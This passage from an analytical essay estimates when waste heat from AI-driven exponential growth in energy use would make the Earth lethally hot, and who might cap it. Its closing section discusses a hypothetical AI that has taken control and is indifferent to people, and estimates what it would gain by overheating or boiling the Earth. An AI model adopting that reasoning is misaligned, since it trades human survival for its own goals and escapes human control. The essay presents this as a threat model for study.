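Zhu and Zhu also use a lower threshold, 1.5 degrees of warming rather than 12. Warming of 1.5 degrees is a serious matter for climate policy, and they fear that it would set off an irreversible ecological collapse. Their calculation is best read as a rough estimate of when greenhouse warming will reach 1.5 degrees.

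### How far temperature lags behind heat

The slow warming of the oceans delays the effects of waste heat, although the imbalance cannot be used to work out when those effects will arrive. For growth over centuries, a delay of a few years is unimportant. If energy use doubles every few months, the delay could be as long as several doublings.

*Long-range persistence in global surface temperatures explained by linear multi-box energy balance* (2017) describes the simplest climate model that can show this delay. It treats the land, air and upper ocean as a single box with one temperature:

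C × (rate of warming) = Q − λT

T is the warming so far, Q is the waste heat per square metre, and C is the heat per square metre needed to warm the box by one degree. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra heat the Earth sheds per degree of warming. The right-hand side is the heat coming in minus the extra heat going out, and the difference warms the box.

If Q grows at a continuous rate r, the warming soon grows at the same rate, so the rate of warming is r × T. Substituting this into the equation gives

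T = Q/(λ + Cr)

At equilibrium, the warming would be Q/λ. The actual warming is smaller by a factor of 1 + Cr/λ, and the temperature therefore trails behind by the time that energy use takes to grow by this factor:

lag = ln(1 + Cr/λ)/r

A reasonable value of C for the upper ocean is 2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre per degree, which is equivalent to a layer of water about 50 metres deep covering the whole planet. The simple formula implies a λ of 3.3 W/m² per degree. For a doubling time of one year:

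C/λ = 6.1 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.92 years

Cr/λ = 1.92 × 0.693 = 1.33

lag = ln(2.33)/0.693 = 1.2 years

With a doubling time of three months, the lag falls to 0.7 years but spans more doublings, 2.7 instead of 1.2. Adding the lag to the earlier times gives the date when the surface would actually be 12 degrees warmer. The columns with feedbacks use a λ of 1.25.

| Doubling time | Lag, simple formula | Time to 12 degrees, simple formula | Lag, with feedbacks | Time to 12 degrees, with feedbacks |
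|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 21.5 years | 2.9 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 11.2 years | 2.2 years | 10.7 years |
| 6 months | 0.9 years | 5.9 years | 1.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 months | 0.7 years | 3.2 years | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 1 month | 4 months | 14 months | 5 months | 14 months |

When growth is this fast, the feedbacks hardly change the date. They reduce the heat needed for 12 degrees of warming by about two-thirds, but they also lengthen the lag, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Feedbacks change how much heat escapes to space, and at these speeds most of the heat goes into the ocean first. By the simple formula, the ocean takes up 57 percent of the waste heat when energy use doubles every year and 84 percent when it doubles every three months.

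Accelerating growth gives a similar result. In the example above, the surface warms by 12 degrees after about 5.8 years, about five months after energy use passes the threshold.

### What the one-box model leaves out

The one-box model's most important omission is the deep ocean. According to *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011), the upper ocean alone would give the surface a response time of about a decade, and mixing with deeper water makes it longer. The model's response time, C/λ, is only 1.9 years by the simple formula and 5.1 years with feedbacks, so the lags in the table may be too short.

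Zhu and Zhu's heat capacity, spread over the Earth's surface, is 9.3 × 10⁸ joules per square metre per degree, nearly five times the value used above. It raises C/λ to nine years by the simple formula. The surface would then be 12 degrees warmer after about 13 years if energy use doubled every year, and after 3.7 years if it doubled every three months. A fivefold error in the heat capacity therefore moves the date by less than two years in the first case and by about six months in the second.

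The deep ocean also matters less when growth is fast. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) models the ocean as a single column through which heat spreads down from the surface. In such a column, heat takes four times as long to reach twice the depth. If energy use doubles every few months, most of the heat was released very recently and has had little time to reach deep water.

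Other factors that the one-box model omits would make lethal heat arrive sooner. The model gives land and sea the same temperature, but land stores much less heat than the ocean and warms faster. People live on land and would release most of their waste heat there. Winds would carry some of it out to sea, so the global average is still useful, but many inhabited places would reach dangerous temperatures before the average did.

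The model also uses a constant λ, even though some feedbacks are slow. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* points out that feedbacks respond to temperature change, not directly to the heating. Water vapour increases within days of the air warming, but large ice sheets could not melt in a few years. This makes the value of 1.25 less certain for very fast growth. The uncertainty has little effect on the dates, because even changing λ from 3.3 to 1.25 moves them by less than a year for doubling times of one year or less.

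### How much warning there would be

By the simple formula, waste heat would warm the planet by 12 degrees only 3.7 doublings of energy use after warming it by 1 degree. With feedbacks, the gap is 3.6 doublings. The lag delays both dates by about the same amount, so it doesn't lengthen the gap.

| Doubling time | Time from 1 degree to 12 degrees |
|---|---|
| 30.5 years (2.3% a year) | About 110 years |
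| 2 years | About 7 years |
| 1 year | 3.6 years |
| 6 months | 22 months |
| 3 months | 11 months |
| 1 month | Less than 4 months |

At historical growth rates, several generations could watch the warming and decide what to do. At a doubling time of three months, warming would rise from 1 degree to 12 in less than a year, or in about six months if growth sped up as in the example above.

Even if people stopped energy use from growing as soon as they noticed 1 degree of warming from waste heat, the ocean would continue to warm until the Earth radiated as much heat as it received. By the simple formula, the final warming would be 2.3 degrees if energy use had been doubling every year and 6.3 degrees if it had been doubling every three months. Feedbacks would raise these figures to 4.5 and 15 degrees. With a three-month doubling time, freezing energy use at 1 degree of warming could therefore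 be too late to keep the final warming below 12 degrees.

A freeze would still slow the warming. In the case that ends at 15 degrees, the Earth would take about eight years to warm by 12 degrees, compared with 11 months if growth continued. People could use those years to shut machines down. This would remove the cause of the warming at once, because machines give off waste heat only while they run, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air long after the fuel has burned. The heat already in the ocean would then take several years to escape.

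Governments would probably have to prepare in advance to act that fast. Shulman argues that if AI systems improve dramatically within months, regulating them will require monitoring and international agreements set up years earlier. Limits on waste heat would require the same preparation, because every country's heat warms the whole planet, and if only one country stopped growing, it would fall behind the others.

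Governments could see the problem in energy statistics much earlier than in temperatures. The simple formula puts energy use at about eight times today's level when waste heat has warmed the Earth by a tenth of a degree, and at 82 times today's level when it has warmed the Earth by 1 degree. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach eight times today's level in three years and the 12-degree threshold seven years after that. If it doubled every three months, governments would have less than two years between the eightfold increase and the threshold.

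## Does it matter where the energy comes from?

The source matters a great deal. The calculations so far treat all the energy people use as new heat, which is right for nuclear fission, fusion, fossil fuels, and sunlight collected in space and sent down. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Land for panels would run out before they warmed the planet by 12 degrees, so reaching that much warming would require another energy source as well.

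### Which sources add new heat

Uranium in rock and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in seawater give off almost no heat until someone puts them in a reactor. Coal stores energy from sunlight that plants captured hundreds of millions of years ago, and burning it adds that energy to the heat the Earth gets from the Sun today. Nachtrieb and Smith call the heat from all these fuels "new" because it was not part of the flow of energy from the Sun to the Earth and back to space.

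Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power for computing thermodynamically safe because these sources only redirect heat that is already flowing. Their claim is nearly right for wind and hydropower, since friction would have turned the energy of moving air and falling water into heat anyway. But Binder considers both too limited to power a much larger economy. The claim is only partly right for solar power, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover and so absorb some light that the ground would have reflected back to space.

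### How much heat solar panels add

Balbi and Lingam derive the extra heat from the change in albedo. Suppose panels cover a fraction f of the Earth's surface and reflect a share As of the sunlight that falls on them, while the Earth as a whole reflects a share A. With average sunlight of S/4, or 340 W/m², the panels absorb

P = (S/4) × f × (1 − As)

Without panels, the same area would have absorbed (S/4) × f × (1 − A). The difference is the new heat:

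Q = (S/4) × f × (A − As)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

Q/P = (A − As)/(1 − As)

If the panels are perfectly black, As is zero and the ratio equals the Earth's albedo, about 0.3. According to the fact-checking site Science Feedback, researchers typically assume that a panel reflects 10 percent of the light, which lowers the ratio to 0.22. A panel that reflects as much light as its surroundings adds no heat.

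A cut to 0.3 offsets 1.7 doublings of energy use. That would delay any given warming by 53 years at 2.3 percent growth, but by less than two years if energy use doubled every year.

However, the ratio understates the heat that solar power adds, because P is all the sunlight the panels absorb, and real panels turn only part of it into electricity. Balbi and Lingam therefore call their result a lower bound. If a panel reflects 10 percent of the light and converts 20 percent into electricity, each watt of electricity adds (0.3 − 0.1)/0.2 = 1 watt of new heat.

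How much heat solar panels add also depends on the ground they cover. In *An open letter to Steve Levitt* (2009), the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert, blogging as raypierre, worked through a deliberately unfavourable case to answer a claim that black solar cells defeat their own purpose. He imagined supplying all the world's electricity, then 2 TW, from perfectly black panels, 15 percent efficient, on bright desert sand that reflects half the light. The panels would absorb 6.7 TW more than the bare sand. Coal plants would release about 6 TW of heat to generate the same electricity, so in this case the two would add roughly the same amount of heat.

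Panels in ordinary places add much less heat per watt of electricity. In *Assessing the dual radiative consequences of urban PV integration*, Zhou, Marathe and colleagues (2025) modelled solar panels on every roof in the Dutch city of Delft. The roofs were already dark, so the city's albedo fell only from 0.158 to 0.156. Their figures work out to 18 megawatts of extra absorbed sunlight for an average of 55 megawatts of electricity, or about a third of a watt of heat per watt of electricity. In *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) used satellite data on 116 large solar farms and found that their albedo was on average only 0.016 lower than that of the surrounding areas. If such a farm turns a tenth of the sunlight on its land, including the gaps between panels, into electricity, it adds about 0.16 watts of heat per watt of electricity.

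Studies of local temperature are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues cite measurements of air 3 to 4 degrees warmer above a solar plant than above the wild land nearby, but also a simulation in which panels slightly cooled Paris. Local results depend heavily on how a model treats heat flow around the panels. Electricity also carries some of the absorbed energy elsewhere, where it becomes heat. For the planet as a whole, only the change in reflected sunlight matters.

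### Why panels on the ground could not boil the oceans

The most heat that solar power on Earth could add is all the sunlight the planet now reflects. If the Earth reflected nothing, it would absorb 340 W/m² instead of 70 percent of that, and the simple formula gives

T = 288 × (1/0.7)^(1/4) = 315 K

This is a warming of 27 degrees, to an average of 42 °C. It is far past the 12-degree threshold but below the moist greenhouse at 330 kelvin (57 °C). Boiling would take 222,000 TW of new heat, which is more than the 173,000 TW of sunlight that reaches the Earth, most of which the planet already absorbs.

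Perfectly black panels on all the land, which makes up 29 percent of the surface, would add less:

Q = 340 × 0.29 × 0.3 = 29.6 W/m²

warming = 288 × [(1 + 29.6/238)^(1/4) − 1] = 8.6 degrees

Both results are much too high because they assume that the ground reflects the sunlight. Clouds send most of the reflected light back to space before it reaches the ground, so panels there cannot capture it. *Atmospheric and surface contributions to planetary albedo* (Donohoe and Battisti, 2010) combines satellite measurements with a simple model in which the atmosphere reflects and absorbs some of the light each time it passes through. It finds that the Earth reflects 31.3 percent of incoming sunlight, of which the atmosphere, mainly its clouds, accounts for 27.7 percentage points and the surface for only 3.6.

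Covering every continent and ocean with black panels would therefore add only 340 × 0.036, or about 12 W/m². By the simple formula, that would warm the Earth by just under 4 degrees, and panels on land alone would warm it by less. With a feedback parameter of 1.25, covering the whole surface would warm it by nearly 10 degrees. That figure includes warming from the loss of reflective ice, which the panels would already have covered, so it is too high in that respect.

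Clouds are the main uncertainty here. In the climate models that Donohoe and Battisti examined, doubling carbon dioxide lowers the Earth's albedo, mostly because the atmosphere reflects less sunlight, but the models disagree about the size of the drop. A planet covered in panels might also lose some of its cloud, which would make it hotter than this estimate.

The atmosphere also reduces the extra heat in Pierrehumbert's desert example. Donohoe and Battisti find that, even in the dry subtropics, it cuts the surface's contribution to the albedo seen from space by about 60 percent. Roughly a third of the light that sand reflects never reaches space, so his 6.7 TW of extra heat should be closer to 4 TW.

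### How far solar power could grow

At a sunny site, Binder expects the plastic-film panels of his fastest energy system to deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre:

200 W/m² of sunlight × 0.25 efficiency × 0.8 for dust, heat and other losses = 40 W/m²

40 W/m² × 1.49 × 10¹⁴ m² of land = 6,000 TW

doublings from today = log₂(6,000/20.8) = 8.2

If energy use doubled every year, these panels would fill all the land in a little over eight years. At 2.3 percent growth a year, it would take about 250 years.

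Even this limit is generous, because it assumes that Siberia and Antarctica get as much sun as a good desert site, and it leaves no room for farms, forests or cities. If half the land were kept for other uses, growth would have to stop one doubling earlier. Covering all the oceans as well as all the land with panels would raise the limit to about 20,000 TW, which allows less than two further doublings.

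Materials could run short sooner. By Binder's figures, the panels would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, little more than two doublings from now. Industry could extract iodine from seawater, and he thinks cells without caesium should be possible. He estimates that covering all the land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper and puts the world's known resources at 1.5 billion. That is enough for a little over a quarter of the land, yet he expects copper to become a constraint only once panels cover most of it. Aluminium could replace some of the copper.

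For a solar economy of this size, finding land would be a more urgent problem than getting rid of heat. By the simple formula, its 6,000 TW of electricity would warm the Earth by less than 4 degrees, while nuclear plants producing the same electricity would release about 18,000 TW of heat and warm it by 10 degrees.

### What could take over from solar

To keep doubling after that, an economy would need an energy source that could grow as fast. Nuclear power is the obvious candidate. Binder calculates that its energy payback time at the physical limit is days to weeks, similar to solar's. But fission plants are large and slow to build, and he expects fusion plants to be even slower.

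The formula for construction delays, r = a × e^(−rτ), shows how much this matters. Suppose that a reactor repaid the energy used to build it in five weeks, so that a is about 10 a year. Without delays, the number of reactors could double every 25 days. If builders had to commit that energy two years before the reactor started, on average, then

r = 10 × e^(−2r) = 1.1 per year

doubling time = 0.693/1.1 = 7.6 months

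This is an optimistic case. At today's production costs, Binder expects an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants to double in closer to two years than one.

Nuclear power also starts from a small base. The world's reactors now produce about 1 TW of heat, which is 14.4 doublings from the 12-degree threshold of 21,700 TW, compared with 10 doublings for total energy use. At two years per doubling, nuclear power alone would take 29 years to reach the threshold. A rich solar economy could shorten this by building reactors faster than they could pay for themselves, but it would have to start long before solar panels filled the land.

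The other candidate is sunlight from space. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts, so supply would not run short for a very long time. Balbi and Lingam point out that mirrors or panels in orbit would avoid the limit on ground-based solar power, but the energy they sent down would heat the planet just as energy from any other outside source does.

Solar panels in orbit would heat the Earth much less than mirrors that shone extra sunlight onto panels on the ground. Orbital panels would leave most of their conversion losses in space, and only the power they beamed down would become heat here. With mirrors, all the conversion losses would also occur on Earth. Binder's payback calculations include neither method and do not cover launch costs.

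| Source of electricity | New heat on Earth per watt of electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors in space, panels on the ground | About 4.5 watts | Panels that reflect 10% and convert 20% |
| Coal or nuclear plant | About 3 watts | One-third efficiency |
| Black panels on bright sand | 3.3 watts, or about 2 after allowing for the atmosphere | Pierrehumbert's example |
| Panels in space that beam power down | 1 watt, plus losses at the receiver | All delivered power becomes heat |
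| Panels on roofs in Delft | 0.3 watts | Zhou and colleagues |
| Typical large solar farm | Up to 0.2 watts | Xu and colleagues' albedo change, with a tenth of the light converted |
| Wind or hydropower | Almost none | The energy would have become heat anyway |

Beaming electricity down from orbit releases about a third as much heat on Earth as generating the same amount in nuclear plants. That difference allows at most 1.6 more doublings of energy use before the heat reaches the same level. Moving the factories into space as well would keep their heat off the Earth entirely.

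### Is there enough fuel?

Fuel is a stock, so what matters is the total energy used along the way. Nachtrieb and Smith add up exponential growth to get

total energy used = (P − P₀)/r

P₀ is today's power and P the power at the end. After many doublings P₀ is negligible, and the total is close to P/r. For the 12-degree threshold and a doubling time of one year:

P = 21,700 TW = 685,000 exajoules a year

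total = 685,000/0.693 = about 1 million exajoules

Slower growth needs far more fuel to reach the same power, because people spend longer at every level on the way up.

| Doubling time | 12 degrees, with feedbacks | 12 degrees, simple formula | Boiling, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 years (2.3% a year) | 11 million EJ | 30 million EJ | 310 million EJ |
| 1 year | 0.35 million EJ | 1 million EJ | 10 million EJ |
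| 3 months | 0.09 million EJ | 0.25 million EJ | 2.5 million EJ |

Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's coal at 578,000 exajoules, its oil at 33,400 and its natural gas at 27,400, or about 640,000 in total. These are resource estimates, so they include deposits that nobody could extract at a profit today. At historical growth rates, fossil fuels would run out long before waste heat became lethal. If energy use doubled every year, they would last 9.4 doublings, which is enough to reach the 12-degree threshold with feedbacks included, but not by the simple formula.

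Their figure for uranium is only 5,620 exajoules. If uranium had to supply all the world's energy while demand doubled every year, that amount would last less than three years. But the figure is based on today's reactors, which use a tiny part of the fuel. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 terajoules, some 150 times what today's reactors get from it. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into usable fuel, could in principle raise the total to nearly 900,000 exajoules, close to the amount needed to reach the 12-degree threshold at one doubling a year. Thorium and the uranium dissolved in seawater would add more.

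The oceans hold enough deuterium that fuel would not limit growth in energy use. A cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of it, and fusing that much would release about 11 terajoules. Nachtrieb and Smith multiply this by the volume of the oceans and get 15.8 trillion exajoules, more than 20 million times the energy in the other fuels combined. With a doubling time of one year, heating the Earth to the boiling point would use less than a millionth of the deuterium. Nobody yet runs a commercial fusion plant, so we don't know how fast people could build them.

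### If the fuel were coal

At historical growth rates, carbon dioxide would overheat the Earth long before waste heat did. According to *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing*, the carbon dioxide from burning a fossil fuel traps more heat within two months than the burning itself released. Over its whole time in the atmosphere, it traps more than 100,000 times as much.

If fossil fuels supplied all the world's energy and use grew 2.3 percent a year, the fossil fuel resources in Nachtrieb and Smith would last about 140 years. Waste heat would then be just under 1 W/m². Pierrehumbert's figures for coal imply that each terawatt-year of heat releases about 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon. They also imply that each doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide traps about 4 W/m² of heat. Even if the oceans and plants took up half the carbon, the rest would trap another 12 to 13 W/m². Binder therefore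 expects the climate, not the supply, to limit the use of coal and gas.

Very fast growth narrows the gap, because carbon dioxide has less time to build up and because each further tonne traps less heat than the one before. Suppose that coal powered seven doublings in seven years:

energy used = (2,660 − 21)/0.693 = 3,800 terawatt-years

carbon released = 3,800 × 0.7 = 2,700 billion tonnes

The air now holds about 900 billion tonnes of carbon. If nearly all of the new carbon stayed in the air, that amount would quadruple and trap another 8 W/m², on top of 5 W/m² of waste heat. With feedbacks, 15 W/m² would warm the Earth by 12 degrees. The combined 13 W/m² would reach that level within a few more months, while waste heat alone would take about another year and a half.

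With a doubling time of three months, the same seven doublings would burn only a quarter as much coal. The new carbon dioxide would trap about 3 W/m², less than the 5 W/m² of waste heat.

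## Would energy use on Earth keep doubling until it became lethal?

At historical growth rates, energy use would probably level off long before it overheated the Earth. An economy run by AI and robots would lack some of the usual limits on growth, so whether its energy use stopped growing in time would depend mainly on who controlled it. More efficient machines, a sunshade or factories in orbit would each delay lethal heat by a fixed number of doublings. People or AI systems could prevent it only by stopping the growth of energy use on Earth.

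### What each delay is worth

Cutting waste heat by some factor delays the threshold by a number of doublings equal to the base-2 logarithm of that factor. If industry could make the same goods with a tenth of the energy, the delay would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings. Moving half of all industry into space would delay the threshold by one doubling.

A sunshade in space would make room for waste heat by removing sunlight. The Earth now absorbs 240 W/m² from the Sun, so if a shade blocked all of it, people could release 240 W/m² of their own without warming the planet:

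240 W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = 122,000 TW

doublings from today = log₂(122,000/20.8) = 12.5

That is 2.5 doublings beyond the 12-degree threshold by the simple formula. It would also leave the Earth in permanent darkness, and every crop would have to grow under lamps. Blocking half the sunlight would allow 1.5 doublings.

| Change | Doublings gained | Delay at 2.3% a year | Delay if energy use doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every 3 months |
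|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of industry moves into space | 1 | 30 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Same output from a quarter of the energy | 2 | 61 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| A shade blocks all sunlight | 2.5 | 76 years | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| Same output from a tenth of the energy | 3.3 | 101 years | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| Half in space, a tenth of the energy and no sunlight | 6.8 | 208 years | 6.8 years | 20 months |

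The combination in the last row would give people two more centuries at historical growth rates, but less than two more years if energy use doubled every three months.

Space has room for about 31 further doublings, by the figures Shulman gave 80,000 Hours, far more than any of these changes would allow on Earth. But moving industry there protects the Earth only if all further growth happens there too. That means half of all industry must be in space after one more doubling, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three.

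Computing would be the easiest industry to move into space, because only data has to come back. Shulman imagines billions of artificial researchers running on orbiting chips and sending drug designs to Earth. Data centres now use only about 0.3 percent of the world's energy, however. Heavy goods are less promising because bringing them down releases so much heat. A kilogram of steel in low orbit moves at 7.8 kilometres a second, so it has 30 MJ of kinetic energy, nearly all of which turns to heat on the way down. That is more than the roughly 20 MJ needed to make the steel on the ground.

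### Can output grow without more energy?

World output has grown faster than energy use for decades. Murphy finds that the energy used per dollar of output falls by 1.1 percent a year. Output grows by about 3 percent a year and energy use by about 2 percent.

A decline at that rate would barely slow very fast growth in energy use. If output doubled every year while energy per unit of output fell by 1.1 percent a year, energy use would double every 1.02 years, and ten doublings would take about ten years and two months instead of ten years. To keep energy use flat while output doubled every year, industry would have to halve its energy per unit of output every year, reaching about a thousandth of today's level after ten years.

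In *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011), an essay republished by the website Resilience, Murphy doubts that efficiency can improve nearly that much. About two-thirds of energy goes into heat engines such as car engines and power stations. A typical power station is 30 to 40 percent efficient, and even a perfect engine running at 1,500 kelvin could reach only 80 percent. Many electric motors and pumps are already about 90 percent efficient, and refrigerators are within a factor of three of their limit.

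Large efficiency gains in small uses also save little energy overall. Murphy estimates that furnaces and water heaters account for a tenth of energy use. Replacing them all with perfect heat pumps would cut their consumption by nine-tenths, but total consumption by only 9 percent. He expects overall efficiency to double at most, though he allows that others might hope for it to triple or quadruple, which would be no more than two doublings.

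Efficiency can even get worse. A reader commenting on *The Kelvin Limit* points out that the newest type of hard drive, which heats the disk with a laser to write data, uses 45 to 60 percent more energy per terabyte than the best conventional drives.

Cheaper energy services also lead people to use more of them. Herrmann-Pillath (2025), in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, expects this rebound to outweigh the savings from more efficient computing, so that total energy use rises. If so, efficiency would not delay lethal heat. He also concludes that heat and other physical constraints will prevent explosive growth, but he doesn't calculate when they would take effect. Waste heat would not stop the early part of such growth, because energy use would still be eight to ten doublings away from lethal levels.

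The economy could also shift towards activities that need little energy, such as counselling or trading art. Murphy accepts this but thinks it cannot support growth forever. Suppose energy and material use stop growing when physical goods make up half of the economy, while total output keeps growing tenfold each century. Physical goods would then be 5 percent of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5 percent after two hundred. Food and energy would become almost free, even though people could not live without them and nobody could produce more. One rich person could then buy the whole supply and raise the price.

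This argument is weaker than his physics. Farming already accounts for only about 1 percent of American output, yet nobody has bought up all the food. An essential good can take up a small share of spending when incomes are high and many producers compete.

Murphy may still be right that output cannot grow forever on a fixed energy supply, but the Earth's temperature depends on energy use rather than output. A rich society that spent its extra income on services could stop increasing its energy use long before its economy stopped growing. This is much less likely in an industrial explosion, since its main products would be machines, metal and power plants.

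### Would growth flatten first?

Murphy expects other limits to end growth in energy use long before waste heat becomes a real concern. In his most optimistic scenario, energy use grows for a while and then settles at a level renewable sources can sustain.

But even if energy use stops growing, it is safe only if it levels off low enough. With feedbacks included, the Earth would warm by 1.6 degrees if energy use levelled off at 1,000 TW, and by about 16 degrees at 10,000 TW.

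Full automation would also weaken two of Murphy's reasons for expecting a low ceiling on energy use, the end of population growth and the decline of fossil fuels. Factories could build robots to do the work, and solar and nuclear power could replace fossil fuels.

Murphy also draws on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that modelled population, industry, resources and pollution. In most of its runs, population and industry outgrew what the planet could support and then collapsed before 2100, because the damage took decades to slow the activity that caused it. Murphy thinks it is too early to dismiss those results. Such a collapse would end the doublings well before the heat became lethal, but it would do terrible harm.

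Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, judge it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would prevent AI-driven explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year. People use about 0.01 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, so even if every artificial worker used as much energy as a person does today, there would be room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

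Three to four orders of magnitude is 10 to 13 doublings, almost the same range as the 10.0 doublings needed to reach the 12-degree threshold and the 13.4 needed to reach boiling. At 30 percent growth a year, with energy use keeping pace, the Earth would reach the 12-degree threshold in 26 years, or 22 with feedbacks. So Erdil and Besiroglu are right that these limits would not block explosive growth early. But they measure the room for growth by incoming sunlight, and people could survive the heat from only the first 8.5 to 10 of those doublings.

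In another passage, they get a smaller figure by dividing 44,000 TW of sunlight by 40 TW of energy use, which leaves room for about a 1,100-fold increase. The sunlight figure is about a quarter of the correct value and the energy figure is about double, so the true ratio is about 8,300. By coincidence, their result is close to the 1,040-fold increase that would warm the Earth by 12 degrees.

Land is the tightest limit Erdil and Besiroglu consider. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If these areas had to expand as fast as output, they would fill all that land after about six doublings, well before the heat became lethal. But output can grow faster than land use, because factories can have many floors and a nuclear plant produces a lot of energy on a small site. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think it unlikely that land, energy or capital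 would block explosive growth, though they are less sure of this than about the fundamental limits.

### Would the heat itself stop growth?

*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) predicts that the planet's ability to shed heat will become the limiting factor if AI produces knowledge on a planetary scale. Carbon-free energy would help only for a while, because further expansion would keep heating the atmosphere.

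Machines tolerate heat much better than people do, so an automated economy could keep growing after the open air had become deadly. Many computer chips run at 60 to 80 °C and would still work in air 12 °C warmer, with somewhat more cooling. Power stations would lose a little efficiency. For an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin, warming the surroundings from 288 to 300 kelvin lowers the maximum theoretical efficiency from 52 to 50 percent.

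Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, model an economy in which warming slows the growth that causes it. Heat damages output directly, and 5 percent of the damage falls on the growth of productivity instead. If industry never learns to produce more output per unit of heat, the economy eventually stops growing. The temperature at which that happens follows from their equations:

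productivity growth without heat damage = 1.9% a year

heat damage to growth that cancels this = 0.019/1.019 = 0.0186

total damage = 0.0186/0.05 = 0.373

0.373 = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.0045 × warming²)

warming = 11.5 degrees

The brake stops growth at almost exactly the temperature that would be lethal for most of today's population. In the main case, heat per unit of output falls by 0.4 percent a year, and the warming levels off at 9.6 degrees. If heat per unit of output falls faster than productivity rises, waste heat never warms the planet further.

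Damage from warming would slow growth less in an economy that doubles every year. By the same equations, 12 degrees of warming would destroy about 38 percent of output, which would slow such an economy considerably but not stop it. Curtis and Lugauer took their damage formula from research on economies that depend on people, so it probably overstates the damage to an automated one.

Their dates are unreliable. In their simulations, waste heat warms the Earth by 1 to 2 degrees by 2100, but the 1.5 percent annual growth in energy use they assume would cause only about 0.04 degrees of warming. The error probably comes from their temperature equation, which leaves out the greenhouse effect. They chose a value for today's waste heat that makes the equation give the Earth's actual temperature of 288 kelvin. This mistake brings the warming forward by about five doublings, or more than two centuries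 at that growth rate, but does not affect the temperature at which growth stops.

### Who would cap the heat?

Anyone who needs Earth's surface to stay habitable has a reason to limit waste heat, and a limit would not make people poor. Holding warming from waste heat to 1 degree would allow 31 times today's energy use, even with feedbacks included.

A country keeps the output of its own factories, but their heat warms everyone. Shulman expects some countries to welcome industry that others restrict. If the United States held back and the United Arab Emirates could raise its income a hundredfold by building, he thinks the Emirates would build. Other governments would then see the gains and come under pressure to follow.

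He considers military rivalry an even stronger pressure. Many countries have restricted nuclear power without becoming helpless against an enemy, but a country that stayed out of an industrial explosion could face rivals with a hundred or a thousand times its output. In an interview for Forethought, Binder also argues that competition makes restraints on growth unstable, and he expects output to double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

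Shulman is still reasonably hopeful that governments would avoid the fastest possible growth. He suggests that even people who strongly favour growth might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. Ten doublings would then take ten years instead of ten months, which would give governments time to negotiate, but the heat at the end would be the same.

A lasting solution would need a cap on the total heat released. Shulman mentions heat quotas or credits that states could receive according to their population, in roughly equal shares, or in proportion to their past economic contribution. He raises them as a way to share wealth more evenly, but they could also keep the Earth habitable if their total were low enough.

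Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation can hold back a technology as valuable as AI. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods at home. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be even harder to control as training becomes cheaper, and they compare the likely result to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

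Waste heat should be easier to police than AI. People can smuggle blueprints and may one day train powerful AI on modest hardware, but nobody can hide an energy supply large enough to overheat the Earth. Even a thousandth of the heat needed for 12 degrees of warming is 22 TW, more than human energy use produces today, so a treaty could tolerate a lot of small-scale cheating. It would be harder to make a powerful country comply once inspectors had caught it.

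### What would an indifferent AI gain from a hot Earth?

AI systems that served people, or cared about them even slightly, would share people's reason to cap energy use before it became lethal, but an AI that had taken control and was indifferent to people might not.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that such an AI would not make even a tiny sacrifice. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. He expects Arnault to refuse, because asking for a small amount does not persuade someone who gets nothing in return. The same reasoning applies to waste heat, though it assumes that the AI is indifferent and does not show that a real one would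 be.

A comment on the essay *On eating the sun* argues that the main drawback of sparing the Earth is the time lost by not turning it into an industrial site immediately. The commenter adds that a democracy would never approve converting the Earth this way, since a majority would not vote for their own deaths.

By a rough calculation, letting the Earth heat up from the 12-degree threshold to the boiling point would allow ten times as much industry on the ground, which could launch a space economy that was ten times larger at the start. This would save at most 3.4 doublings of growth in space. Those doublings would take 3.4 years if industry in space doubled every year, ten months if it doubled every three months, and ten days if it doubled every three days.

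Informal guesses about the time gained by boiling the oceans range similarly from days to several years. People who think it would not happen argue that such a small gain would matter little to anyone patient, and that human wishes would probably still have some influence even after an AI takeover. They also expect that a civilisation able to boil its oceans would have learned to settle conflicts peacefully.

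Using the Earth first would save more time if building in space is slow. *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes a plan to take Mercury apart and build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun over about three decades. At that pace, an impatient AI would have more reason to start with the Earth.

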